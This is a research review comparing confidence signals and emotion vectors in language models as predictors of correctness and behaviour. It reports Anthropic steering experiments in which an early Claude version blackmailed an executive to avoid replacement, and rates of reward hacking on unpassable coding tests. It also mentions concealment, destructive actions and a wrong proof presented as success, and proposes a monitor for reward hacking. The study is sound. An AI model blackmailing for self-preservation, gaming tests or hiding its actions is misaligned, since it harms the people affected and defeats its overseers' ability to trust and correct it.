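Researchers have tested three confidence signals from language models widely enough to compare them: stated confidence, the probability of the answer's tokens, and probes. Comparisons within one study are the safest because every signal refers to the same answers. The share of correct answers ranges from 25% to about two thirds across studies, so a lower ECE or Brier score in one study doesn't mean that its signal is better. AUROC is easier to compare across studies, although it rises when a test mixes very easy questions with very hard ones.

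### Probes and stated confidence

Sarfati and colleagues studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model whose developer trained it to forecast news events. For example, one question requires the model to name the court where a rapper charged with a terror offence will have his first hearing. Most prompts include five news articles. In the test, the model attempted each of 302 questions ten times, and another language model judged whether each answer matched what happened. The researchers repeated the comparison on two general-purpose models, with 2,960 test attempts each.

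| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated | ECE, probe | ECE, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

For the forecasting model, stated confidence and the probe separated right answers from wrong ones equally well, but the probe was better calibrated. Stated confidence was roughly accurate below 50% and too high above it. Answers with a stated confidence of about 93% were right 70% of the time, and those at about 75% were right 44% of the time. Stated confidence was still informative, with a Brier score of 0.190. The model gets roughly 37% of such questions right, and a constant forecast of 37% would score about 0.233, which gives stated confidence a skill score of about 18%.

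The comparison favours the probe in two ways. First, the researchers trained the probe on outcomes but didn't apply a calibration map to stated confidence. Doing so might have closed much of the gap. Second, they justify their choice of probe with its results on the same 3,020 attempts, after trying 756 combinations of 36 layers, three types of probe and seven points in the reasoning. Picking the best of so many combinations tends to overstate how well it performs. The probe's lead in ECE was smaller on questions from two other news sources (0.064 against 0.089 for Sky Sports, and 0.140 against 0.178 for Al Jazeera).

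The GLM results avoid the second problem because the researchers chose those probes using separate validation questions. But the GLM models sometimes wrote a draft answer or a probability in the middle of their reasoning, where the probe could pick it up. Removing the attempts where this happened left 423 usable attempts for GLM-4.7-Flash, and the probe's lead in AUROC shrank to 0.055, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.111. For GLM-4.5-Air, 1,747 attempts remained and the lead was 0.110 (0.069 to 0.149). Probes trained on shuffled outcomes scored close to chance, as expected.

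A test using 580 attempts at 145 competition mathematics problems applied an isotonic map to stated confidence as well. One of the models was a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state calibrated confidence. With the map, its stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143), but the probe better separated correct from incorrect answers, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for token probabilities, the best alternative. For the ordinary Qwen3-8B, the probe did better on both measures. Its ECE was 0.083, against 0.270 for token probabilities with an isotonic map.

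Kale also found that probes outperformed the confidence that models stated after answering, in tests of five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The probes' AUROC was higher by 0.10 on factual questions, 0.07 on mathematics and 0.15 on logic.

Probes and similar methods do worse on unfamiliar tasks. In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) collected 347,496 answers with written reasoning from six open models. They trained more than ten kinds of estimator on problems from ten datasets and tested them on six others, which covered medicine, law, finance, mathematics and general reasoning. A classifier that used the text of the reasoning had the best average AUROC, but it was only 0.672. More elaborate models of the internal states did not beat it. A different method had the best ECE, 0.148. The change of datasets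 probably explains part of the low scores, since Kale's predictors also failed to transfer reliably between domains.

### Forecasts that are settled before the reasoning

Sarfati and colleagues probed the forecasting model's activations at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, and reached an AUROC of about 0.76, matching the probe of activations late in the reasoning. All ten attempts at a question share the same prompt, so a probe at that point cannot distinguish good attempts from bad ones at the same question. Its AUROC comes entirely from distinguishing between questions, which was also the main strength of Hathidara's trained agents.

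The model was right 86% to 94% of the time when the news articles mentioned the correct answer and 26% to 33% of the time when they did not, so a probe could score well just by detecting that the articles contain a plausible answer. To show that the probe detects more than this, an evaluator would have to compute its AUROC separately for questions where the articles mention the correct answer and questions where they do not.

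The researchers tested the effect of reasoning more directly in a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. They inserted an empty reasoning section, which forced the model to answer immediately, and compared the results with ordinary attempts. The immediate answer matched the most common answer after reasoning on 67% of the main test questions, and on 64% and 56% of two sets of Al Jazeera questions. Average confidence hardly changed, and confidence in the two conditions had a rank correlation of 0.90 on the main test. Reasoning raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning led to the correct answer in 4% of cases and to the same wrong answer in 72%.

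On the main test, reasoning changed the model's answer to about a third of the questions but rarely changed how sure the model said it was. A confidence rating taken before the reasoning may therefore be nearly as good for an evaluator as one taken after it, and an immediate answer is 50 to 70 times cheaper.

The spread of probability over a model's eight most likely answers is another confidence signal. One study divided questions into thirds by this spread. After reasoning, the model was right on 56% of the questions with the narrowest spread, 39% of the middle third and 13% of those with the widest. A classifier based on such signals let the model skip its reasoning when the answer already seemed settled, which saved 30% to 47% of the tokens with no measurable loss of accuracy. Stated confidence was less useful for this decision because it reflects how hard a question is but barely indicates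 whether reasoning would help.

A model's written reasoning can also fail to show what influenced its forecast. Sarfati and colleagues removed news articles from the 8-billion-parameter model's prompts, one at a time. In 460 cases the model's stated probability moved by more than 5 points, but in 107 of those the reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. A probe's reading moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of those 107.

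### Confidence before and after answering

*Beyond Calibration*, also by Kale, compares a model's feeling of knowing with the confidence it states after seeing its own answer. The tests used 750 trivia questions, 500 mathematics problems and 400 logic puzzles.

| Model | Task | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
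| GPT-5.4 | Mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4 | Logic | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mathematics | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.767 | 0.695 |

Most of these changes are within their margins of error. The 95% intervals don't overlap for only three of them: GPT-5.4 became better calibrated on logic, Claude became worse calibrated on logic, and Claude became much better at recognising its wrong answers in mathematics. The paper suggests that a long chain of reasoning can create false certainty. Its experiments also limited output to 450 tokens, which may have cut some reasoning short.

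Kale's other paper casts doubt on the last of these results. After rounding, its figures for the two commercial models match those in the table except for two ECEs on logic. One is Claude's ECE after answering, which the other paper gives as 0.27 rather than 0.47, so calibration there improves after answering instead of worsening. The papers name different sets of questions, but so many of their figures match that they can't count as independent tests.

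Results were more consistent for the five open models. Kale tested each on factual recall, mathematics and logic. In all 15 combinations of model and domain, AUROC was higher after answering than before, by 0.02 to 0.08. ECE fell in 14 combinations and did not change in the other. Kale selected questions so that neither right nor wrong answers exceeded 65% of the total. This makes the three domains easier to compare, but the ECEs would not apply to a system that is right 90% of the time.

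Asking a model for its confidence after it answers costs 2.3 to 2.5 times as much as asking beforehand. This difference matters if the signal is used to decide whether the model should attempt the question or, for example, pass it to a stronger model. If the system has to answer anyway, asking afterwards adds only one short query.

A probe can give a better reading without the wait. The table shows average AUROCs for the five open models.

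| Signal | Factual | Logic | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated before answering | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Stated after answering | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Probe before answering | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Distilled probe before answering | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Probe after answering | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

To build the distilled probe, Kale first trained a probe on the model's activations after it had answered. Kale then trained a second predictor to estimate the first probe's output from the activations before the answer, so in use the distilled probe needs only the question.

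*Beyond Calibration* also tested the two commercial models in Marathi, a language of western India. Translating the English questions changed ECE by at most 0.05. The models did much worse on 201 questions that three native speakers wrote about local events. For confidence given before answering, ECE was 0.421 for GPT-5.4 and 0.378 for Claude, compared with 0.195 and 0.071 on English trivia. For confidence given after answering, it was 0.287 and 0.255 on the local questions. Lower accuracy alone could explain much of this. AUROC was 0.03 to 0.10 lower than on English trivia, but its margin of error with 201 questions is at least 0.08. A calibration map fitted to common knowledge may therefore be badly wrong for local knowledge, even in the same language.

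Two annotators sorted 200 wrong answers by cause. Average confidence was highest for answers with invented facts, at 84% before answering and 76% afterwards, and lowest for answers with reasoning errors.

### Stated confidence and answer probabilities

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 four-option factual questions. They recorded the probability each model assigned to its chosen option and, in a separate query, asked it to rate its confidence using one of ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain". GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Qwen answered 64% to 68% of the questions correctly.

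| Model | AUROC, stated | AUROC, answer probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.533 | 0.631 |
| GPT-4o | 0.546 | 0.746 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.559 | 0.681 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.604 | 0.703 |

The paper also reports an AUROC of 0.90 for GPT-4o, but alongside the calibration step, which used a different set of 1,000 questions.

Stated confidence was also worse calibrated, with ECEs between 0.16 and 0.27. An isotonic map fitted on the calibration questions reduced the ECE to 0.032 or less for every model, but no such map could improve the weak discrimination.

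Stated confidence and answer probability had a correlation of only 0.32 to 0.43, so each contained information that the other lacked. Kumaran and colleagues trained probes on Gemma's activations just before it answered to find out where the two signals come from. The activations explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in answer probability. Adding either signal to the activations did little to improve predictions of the other. The researchers conclude that each signal reflects only part of a richer internal state.

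A probe trained on that state to predict whether Gemma's answer was right had an AUROC of 0.59, slightly below the roughly 0.62 for answer probability. In other studies, probes had a large advantage. This result comes from one model and a single point before the answer, on a test where even the best of the model's own signals was weak.

Both signals nevertheless helped predict the models' behaviour, which a signal can do even when it barely tracks correctness. When the researchers added a fifth option, declining to answer, the models chose it more often on questions where their earlier confidence had been low. Stated confidence improved this prediction in all four models, even after the researchers accounted for answer probability and difficulty.

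The researchers also tested cause and effect in Gemma by adding a direction for high or low confidence to its activations. The share of questions it declined ranged from 7.0% at the strongest high-confidence setting to 66.5% at the strongest low-confidence setting. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 53.7% and 59.2% respectively. Declining many more questions therefore raised accuracy by only 5.5 percentage points, as one would expect from a signal that only weakly separates right answers from wrong ones.

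### Confidence in an answer presented as the model's own

A model's confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models multiple-choice questions from MMLU with an answer already filled in, either in the model's own turn of the conversation or in the user's. They used each of the four options as the answer in turn, so exactly 25% of the answers were correct.

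The models were more confident in the answer when it was presented as their own. The average difference was 16 percentage points for the probability they assigned to the word "true", 18 for stated percentages and 27 for verbal ratings such as "high". Expected calibration error (ECE) was also higher, by 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26 respectively. The effect varied greatly between models. For stated percentages, it was 35 points in Qwen3-30B but only 1.5 in Llama 3.1 70B.

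The same pattern appeared with grade-school mathematics, questions about common misconceptions and MMLU questions without answer options. GPT-5.2, the only commercial model in the study, was 8 to 22 points more confident in answers presented as its own. This is the opposite of sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend moving the model's answer into the user's turn before asking the model for its confidence. This is easy to do and reduces overconfidence, but much of it remains. Only one of the four options can be correct, so the model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The total was between 198% and 315% when answers were in the model's turn, and between 135% and 243% when they were in the user's turn.

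A calibration map could also correct the overconfidence. Moving the answer to another speaker's turn would be more valuable if it raised AUROC too, but the researchers did not report AUROC. The log has to record whose turn contained the answer, because a map fitted to one arrangement will be wrong for the other.

The same study found that training a raw model to be an assistant worsens its calibration. Across the six models, this training raised the ECE of answer probabilities by an average of 0.13, although accuracy improved by almost 4 points. Using the chat format added another 0.03 to the ECE.

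### Forecasts of real events

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench, which is built from questions on Kalshi, a US exchange where people trade on whether events will happen. The test used 300 questions that closed in October and November 2025, after the models' training data ended, which helps protect the test against memorised answers. The outcome was "yes" for 40% of the questions, so always answering "no" would be right 60% of the time, and a constant forecast of 40% would have a Brier score of 0.240.

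| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 0.227 | 5.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 0.339 | −40.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 0.346 | −43.7% |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 0.347 | −44.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 0.433 | −79.9% |

Nel concludes that four of the five models forecast worse than the base rate, but the published figures suggest that some models may not have given the probability they were asked for. The prompt asked for a yes-or-no answer and then for the probability of "yes". If a model followed this instruction, counting every probability above 50% as a "yes" should be right about as often as its written answers. For Claude, this method is right 66% of the time, close to the 69% accuracy of its written answers. For GPT-5.2, it is right 41% of the time, compared with 65% for its written answers. For the other three models, it is right 46%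 to 52% of the time.

GPT-5.2 also gave a probability below 50% only once in 300 questions. The four models probably stated their confidence in their own answer, so a confident "no" was recorded as a confident "yes". Their negative skill scores may therefore come mostly from a mix-up about what the number meant. The models would still be overconfident if their numbers were read as confidence in their own answers. GPT-5.2, for example, would have an average confidence of 80% and an accuracy of 65%.

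Claude's positive score is also weak evidence of skill. Its Brier score is 0.013 better than the constant forecast's, with a margin of error of about 0.028. Among categories with at least 20 questions, the share of "yes" outcomes ranged from 21% for elections to 60% for companies. Using each category's share as the forecast for all its questions would have scored 0.224 overall, slightly better than Claude. This method has an unfair advantage because the shares come from the outcomes of the same questions, but its score shows that a forecaster would need very little knowledge to match Claude's result.

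The Eternis model's skill of about 18% is not comparable with these figures, even though the base rates are similar. The Eternis model predicted whether its own answer was correct, often with that answer in its context, while the models in KalshiBench predicted whether an event would happen.

An evaluator could also judge a model's intuition by its choices, without asking for a probability. For example, a test could have a model and human experts each choose experiments, then compare the results. A model could do well on this test and still misjudge how likely each experiment was to succeed, so its stated probabilities would need a separate check.

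### Which differences recur

| Difference | Evidence for it | Exceptions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence is too high | Forecasting, trivia, mathematics, logic and multiple choice, in open and commercial models | A map largely corrects it on familiar questions |
| Probes discriminate better than stated confidence | GLM-4.5-Air and the average of Kale's five open models in three domains | A tie in the Eternis model; uncertain in GLM-4.7-Flash |
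| Answer probabilities discriminate better than stated confidence | All four models of Kumaran and colleagues | One set of multiple-choice questions |
| Confidence discriminates better after answering | All 15 combinations of open model and domain, and five of six for commercial models | Small gains, all from one author's two papers |
| Models trust answers presented as their own | Seven models, four kinds of question for the six open ones | Size varies greatly; effect on discrimination unknown |

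The first of these differences has the broadest support but matters least, because a few hundred outcomes are often enough to correct it. Differences in discrimination matter more when choosing a source. For an open model, the evidence favours training a probe on the tasks where the evaluator will use it. If a commercial model reveals token probabilities, they are worth recording alongside stated confidence, especially on multiple-choice questions.

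Several results rest on a single model or family. The evidence that forecasts are largely fixed before reasoning begins comes only from the Eternis models, and the evidence for two signals drawn from one internal state comes only from Gemma. One paper found that Claude was worse calibrated after solving logic puzzles, but the other did not. The newest commercial models in the studies of stated confidence are GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both companies have since released stronger models, so anyone using a current one has to measure its signals again.

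## Whether emotion-like signals predict outcomes

Unlike a confidence score, which estimates how likely an answer is to be right, an emotion vector doesn't refer to a particular outcome. If the "desperate" direction in a model's activations becomes more active, we can learn what that predicts only by recording later outcomes. Psychologists have debated a similar question about people since the 1990s.

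### Gut feelings in a card game

The neurologist Antonio Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis holds that bodily emotional signals help people choose well by marking options that turned out badly in the past. Part of the evidence came from patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the front of the brain. *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (Glover, 2026) describes these patients as keeping their intellectual abilities and recognizing which options were bad, but failing to avoid them.

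Damasio's group used the Iowa Gambling Task to study whether emotion-like signals predict outcomes. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (Ho, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules. A player starts with a loan of $2,000 and draws 100 cards from four decks. Decks A and B pay $100 a card and decks C and D pay $50, but the penalties in A and B are so large that they lose money in the long run. Penalties are frequent in A and C, and rare but severe in B and D, so a player learns little about a deck from a few cards.

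In 1997 Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues reported that healthy players began to favour the good decks before they could explain why. The players also sweated slightly more before drawing from a bad deck, which the researchers took to be the bodily signal guiding their choices. In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned players in more detail and found that they knew much more about the decks than the earlier researchers had thought. When players chose well, they could nearly always report knowledge that would have justified the choice.

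Both sides can accept that sweating goes with good choices, but they disagree about whether it adds anything to what the player already knows. If the sweating results from that knowledge, it could predict choices well and still add nothing, like the coding agent's familiarity signal, which duplicates ease. A direct test would compare predictions of each choice from reported knowledge alone with predictions from knowledge and sweating together. The patients' poor choices seem to support Damasio, but brain damage can impair other abilities too, so those choices don't show how much the bodily signal itself contributes.

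### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic studied what emotion vectors do inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers derived 171 vectors, each from 1,200 stories that convey an emotion without using its name or direct synonyms. They also removed directions that varied strongly in emotionally neutral dialogues. The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. For example, when a user reports taking a painkiller, the "afraid" reading rises and the "calm" reading falls as the stated dose becomes dangerous.

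The researchers measured the model's preferences by having it choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, then converted the choices into chess-style Elo scores. Activation of the "blissful" signal correlated with these scores at 0.71, and activation of the "hostile" signal at −0.74. With 64 activities, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.71 correlation is about 0.56 to 0.81. The activities ranged from being trusted with something important to helping defraud elderly people, so the correlation may come largely from differences between pleasant and harmful activities. It could be much weaker among the ordinary tasks an operator must choose between.

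The researchers also steered the model by adding a vector to its activations while it processed text. Steering with "blissful" raised the Elo scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a gain of 212 points raises an activity's chance of being chosen over an equally rated alternative from 50% to 77%, if the alternative's score stays the same.

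Steering also had large effects on misbehaviour. In one test, an early version of the model learned from company emails that another system would replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Moderate steering towards "desperate" raised this to 72%, and steering equally strongly towards "calm" lowered it to 0%. Another experiment used seven programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The rate of reward hacking, which here means passing the tests by a trick that defeats their purpose, rose from about 5% with the strongest steering away from "desperate" to about 70% with the strongest steering towards it.

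Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so negative emotions don't always make the model more dangerous. Steering towards anger increased blackmail up to a point, beyond which the model exposed the affair to the whole company and lost its leverage. Graders did not count such disclosures as blackmail, so an evaluator who used blackmail as the outcome would record some of the most extreme runs as false alarms.

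### Correlation, influence and prediction

| Claim | Evidence it requires | Anthropic's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The vector correlates with preference | Readings and choices for the same activities | Correlations of 0.71 and −0.74 |
| The vector changes behaviour | A change to the vector with the task held fixed | Large effects on preferences, blackmail and reward hacking |
| The vector forecasts an outcome | Readings taken beforehand and scored on new cases | Higher "desperate" readings on prompts that produced more blackmail |

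The evidence for the last claim is thin. The researchers wrote six versions of the blackmail scenario and ran each 50 times. "Desperate" readings before the reply were generally higher for the versions that led to more blackmail. But all 50 runs of a version start from the same text and so have the same reading before the reply, which means the comparison has only six data points. It also can't show whether the signal distinguishes runs of the same version that end in blackmail from those that don't.

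The paper's main text gives no hit rates, false-alarm rates or AUROC for any behaviour. For each vector, the researchers ranked more than 6,000 test transcripts by activation and examined the top 50. This shows what transcripts with high readings look like, but not how often misbehaviour follows a low reading. The study contains one successful forecast, of the emotional tone of the model's reply, but it measures that tone with the same vectors used to predict it. Across eight prompts, readings just before the reply had a correlation of 0.87 with readings during its first 20 tokens.

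An emotion vector can influence behaviour without being useful for forecasting it. Steering may push activations further than they normally move, or activation of the "desperate" vector may rise just as much in runs where the model admits that a task is impossible. In Anthropic's example of reward hacking, this activation rises after each failed test and falls once the hack works. A simple count of failed tests would also have risen before the hack.

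A signal can also forecast an outcome without causing it. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) argues that the vectors may only be proxies for the model's situation, such as having few options left. The evidence comes from Anthropic's published tests of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. While the model attempted a proof that could not succeed, "desperate" rose, and it fell when the model settled on a trivial approach. "Hopeful" and "satisfied" then rose as the model presented a wrong proof, so the rise in "satisfied" was not a sign of success.

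The same tests suggest that one emotion vector can need a different calibration for each outcome. Desperation rose before reward hacking, but in another set of tasks, negative emotion vectors reduced destructive actions and positive ones increased them. For episodes in which the model concealed what it had done, Anthropic reported other internal readings but none from emotion vectors, so outsiders cannot tell whether those vectors would have flagged the concealment. Even the link with preference was unstable. Readings on preferred tasks correlated at 0.35 to 0.43 with arousal (intensity) but only −0.14 to 0.22 with valence (how positive an emotion is).

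If Peiris is right, the vectors could still provide useful warnings, but they would be less likely to add anything to a log that already describes the situation. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) finds that the main axis of emotion vectors also tracks valence in two small open models, with correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83. It suggests using such vectors for early warnings, but a correlation with valence doesn't show that the vectors predict behaviour.

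### Putting a stored emotion back into a model

Glover tested whether emotion adds anything to knowledge in Gemma 3 1B, a one-billion-parameter model. The method records activations while the model reads about an experience and keeps the 50 features that differ most from the average experience. When a similar situation comes up later, the method puts a scaled copy of this pattern back into the model's activations. Unlike Maia and McClelland, Glover could withhold the knowledge and supply only the emotion.

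The model had to choose between a blue path, where earlier travellers had been injured or delayed, and a red path, where they had travelled safely. Each condition had 40 valid responses.

| What the model had | Chose the good path |
|---|---|
| Neither | 20% |
| Emotion alone | 22% |
| Written knowledge alone | 52% |
| Knowledge and emotion | 80% |

Glover concludes that emotion amplifies knowledge but can't replace it. Adding emotion to knowledge raised the rate of good choices by about 28 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 8 to 47 points. This gain depended entirely on the order of the options. The model tended to prefer blue and whichever path came first. When blue came first, adding emotion raised good choices from 10% to 70%. The totals imply that when red came first, the model chose well 95% of the time with knowledge alone and 90% with both.

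Glover also tried a range of injection strengths on this task and chose the one at which good choices jumped from 15% to 67%. At that strength, about half of the responses drifted into unrelated stories. None of the four conditions combined knowledge with a random pattern of equal strength, so the benefit may not have come from the emotional content.

In a second experiment, the model continued stories set in places that resembled a dangerous one to varying degrees, and another model rated how threatening each continuation was. The ratings rose more steeply with resemblance under emotion alone (a slope of 0.80) than under no memory (0.56). Knowledge alone gave a slope of 1.20, and adding emotion to it gave 1.13. Emotion had an effect by itself but added nothing to knowledge, the reverse of the result with the two paths.

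### Emotions that leave no trace in the text

In Glover's experiments, the injection was active while the model responded, but Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, switched it off before the model chose. They first had an unsteered model write short passages about two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". They then had it reprocess the text, adding a positive or negative direction only during the passages about one zone, and asked which zone it would rather continue in.

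The visible text was identical in every condition, so any difference had to come from the model's cache, which stores the results of processing earlier text for use with later words. A log of the text alone would not have shown this influence. In five of seven open models, positive steering made the steered zone more attractive and negative steering made it less so. Steering in random directions at the same strength had much smaller effects.

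Steering passages about a visit by someone called Maya moved the model's own choice about as much as steering passages about the model's own visit, with ratios of 0.99 to 1.08 in three models. The effect therefore doesn't seem to be a memory of how the model itself felt. Berg and Kaiser suggest that steering mainly gives the zone a value that applies to anyone choosing. Neither zone was better, so the experiment measures how much the hidden state influences choices but can't test whether it predicts outcomes.

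### Induced and stated feelings

An ordinary conversation can also introduce emotion. Ho and colleagues asked models to imagine a scene that would evoke happiness, sadness, anger or anxiety, kept the scene in the conversation, and then had the models play the Iowa Gambling Task. They tested four models in three agent designs, with 18 runs per setting. Emotion had no significant average effect on how well the agents chose.

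Anger changed how some agents played. With one simple design, Qwen2.5-7B settled on a single deck about 11 rounds earlier when angry, while GPT-oss-20b settled later. In another design, GPT-oss-20b was less likely to recover from a bad first 20 rounds when angry. But anger did not significantly change the quality of choices in rounds 21 to 40 in any combination of model and design. With this many comparisons, some of these effects may be due to chance.

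Another way to get an emotion-like signal is to ask a model how an outcome would feel. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) asked ten models to rate gains and losses of £0.20 to £12 on a scale from −50 to 50 and to choose between gambles and sure amounts. The ratings did not reliably explain a model's choices better than the amounts of money did.

The ratings also depended on whether the models rated the amounts separately or together. When each amount had its own prompt, models often gave even small sums near-maximal ratings, and most rated gains more strongly than equal losses. When two of the models rated all the amounts together, their ratings became almost proportional to the money. A calibration map fitted to separate ratings would therefore be wrong for joint ones.

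### Studies that come close to a forecast

In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) turn emotion-related activations into probabilities and score them on held-out cases. Three models labelled the emotion in Reddit comments. For each pair of emotions, the researchers found a boundary in the activations that separated comments with one emotion from comments with the other. Wrong answers tended to lie closer to the boundary than right ones, so the researchers used the distance to estimate the probability that a label was right.

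| Model | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy of predicting right or wrong | Always predicting "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.813 | 0.011 | 77.6% | 69.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.871 | 0.007 | 85.7% | 82.2% |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 0.822 | 0.011 | 80.1% | 75.6% |

The scores are good, but the signal concerns emotions in the text, and the outcome is whether the model named them correctly. The method also links each wrong answer to the pair of chosen and true labels. In use, nobody would know the true label, so choosing the right boundary would be harder. The study does not compare the distances with the models' stated confidence.

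*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) used emotion directions in two small Qwen models to correct judgments of whether a text was positive or negative. This improved accuracy, but did not consistently beat corrections based only on the margin, meaning how strongly the model preferred one label to the other. Much of the useful information in the emotion directions may therefore have been available from the model's ordinary output.

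*From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) comes closer to the right timing because it monitors an agent's reasoning before each action. It estimates the action's risk from the decision context, the model's uncertainty and an activation signal linked to reward hacking. The activation signal is not an emotion vector, but the same method would suit one.

### The missing test

A search of research preprints in December 2026 found no study that records an emotion vector before an outcome, maps it to a probability and compares it on new cases with both the base rate and stated confidence. Unpublished work inside AI companies may exist. For a coding agent and reward hacking, the test could run as follows:

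1. **Fix the signal.** Choose the emotion, the layer and the tokens to average before looking at outcomes. Use only text that the agent writes, because "desperate" also responds to other people's distress. In the blackmail test, it rose when the model read the executive's plea for secrecy.
2. **Read it early.** Take the reading at a set point, such as the end of the tenth step, and include only runs in which no hack has happened yet. At the same point, ask a separate copy of the conversation for the probability that the agent will cheat, so that the question doesn't affect the run.
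3. **Record every outcome.** Have a reviewer who can't see the readings decide whether each run contained a hack, including runs with low readings.
4. **Fit the maps.** On past runs, fit one Platt map for the activation and another for the stated probability.
5. **Compare on new runs.** Score both against the base rate. Then check whether adding the activation improves a forecast that already uses the stated probability and simple facts such as the number of failed tests.

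The last comparison can change the conclusion. In an invented set of 1,000 runs, the agent hacks in 100, and "desperate" spikes in 190:

| Runs | Hacks after a spike | Hacks without a spike |
|---|---|---|
| At least three failed tests | 60 of 150 (40%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Fewer failed tests | 1 of 40 (2.5%) | 19 of 760 (2.5%) |
| All | 61 of 190 (32%) | 39 of 810 (5%) |

On its own, the spike looks like a good alarm, catching 61% of hacks with a false-alarm rate of 14% and an AUROC of 0.73. But once the evaluator knows whether at least three tests have failed, the spike doesn't help predict a hack. These results illustrate Maia and McClelland's objection. The spike would help if, among runs with many failed tests, 60% ended in a hack after a spike and only 10% did so without one. The vector might be most useful when the agent has a reason to hide its plans, because the agent's stated probability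 would then be least trustworthy.

An evaluator can't use runs with an injected emotion in this test. Suppose an evaluator pools 100 runs steered strongly towards "desperate" with 100 steered strongly against it. At Anthropic's reward-hacking rates of 70% and 5%, the direction of steering would predict reward hacking with an AUROC of 0.85. That figure would reflect the evaluator's choice of settings and wouldn't show whether natural changes in desperation predict anything. The injection also changes the outcome being forecast and may change the stated confidence used for comparison.

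The scored runs should start from fresh conversations without steering, because Berg and Kaiser's results show that an injection's effects can remain in the cache after it is switched off. If the deployed system calms the model whenever "desperate" spikes, the evaluator also needs a random share of runs in a safe test environment where a spike triggers no response.

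## Testing whether a calibrated signal is only fitted to its own history

Suppose a module sorts tasks into 200 kinds and stores the outcomes of five past tasks of each kind. For a new task, it reports the past success rate of that kind, which can be 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. But every task actually has a 70% chance of success, whatever its kind.

| Expected result | Module on its own record | Module on new tasks | Constant forecast of 70% |
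|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.168 | 0.252 | 0.210 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

On its own 1,000 tasks, the module is perfectly calibrated, because tasks of the kinds it rates at 80% succeeded exactly 80% of the time. It also seems to discriminate better than the ease signal, which has an AUROC of 0.643. On new tasks, it does worse than always predicting 70%.

The Brier scores follow from a short calculation. Let p be the true success rate (0.7), n the number of stored outcomes per kind (5) and r the success rate the module has stored for a kind. On the stored tasks, a kind's average Brier score is r(1 − r). Across kinds, r has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/n, so the expected score is

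p − [p² + p(1 − p)/n] = p(1 − p)(1 − 1/n) = 0.21 × 0.8 = 0.168

On a new task, the outcome is independent of r, so the variance of r adds to the variance of the outcome:

p(1 − p) + p(1 − p)/n = 0.21 × 1.2 = 0.252

The mean squared error of a constant 70% forecast is only the second variance, 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The module therefore appears to beat the constant forecast by 0.042 on its record, but does worse by the same amount on new tasks. About 34 of the 200 kinds succeeded five times out of five by luck. The module gives new tasks of those kinds a 100% chance of success, but 30% of them fail.

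The size of the error depends on how many outcomes each stored rate is based on. With 100 outcomes per kind, the score would be 0.208 on the record and 0.212 on new tasks. The map for the ease signal stores two rates, based on 600 and 400 tasks, and its expected score on new tasks is only about 0.0008 worse than on its record. The risk is greatest for maps with many categories or a separate curve for each small task type. Shrinkage with a weight of 10 would bring the module's score on new tasks to 0.215, which is much better but still no improvement on the constant.

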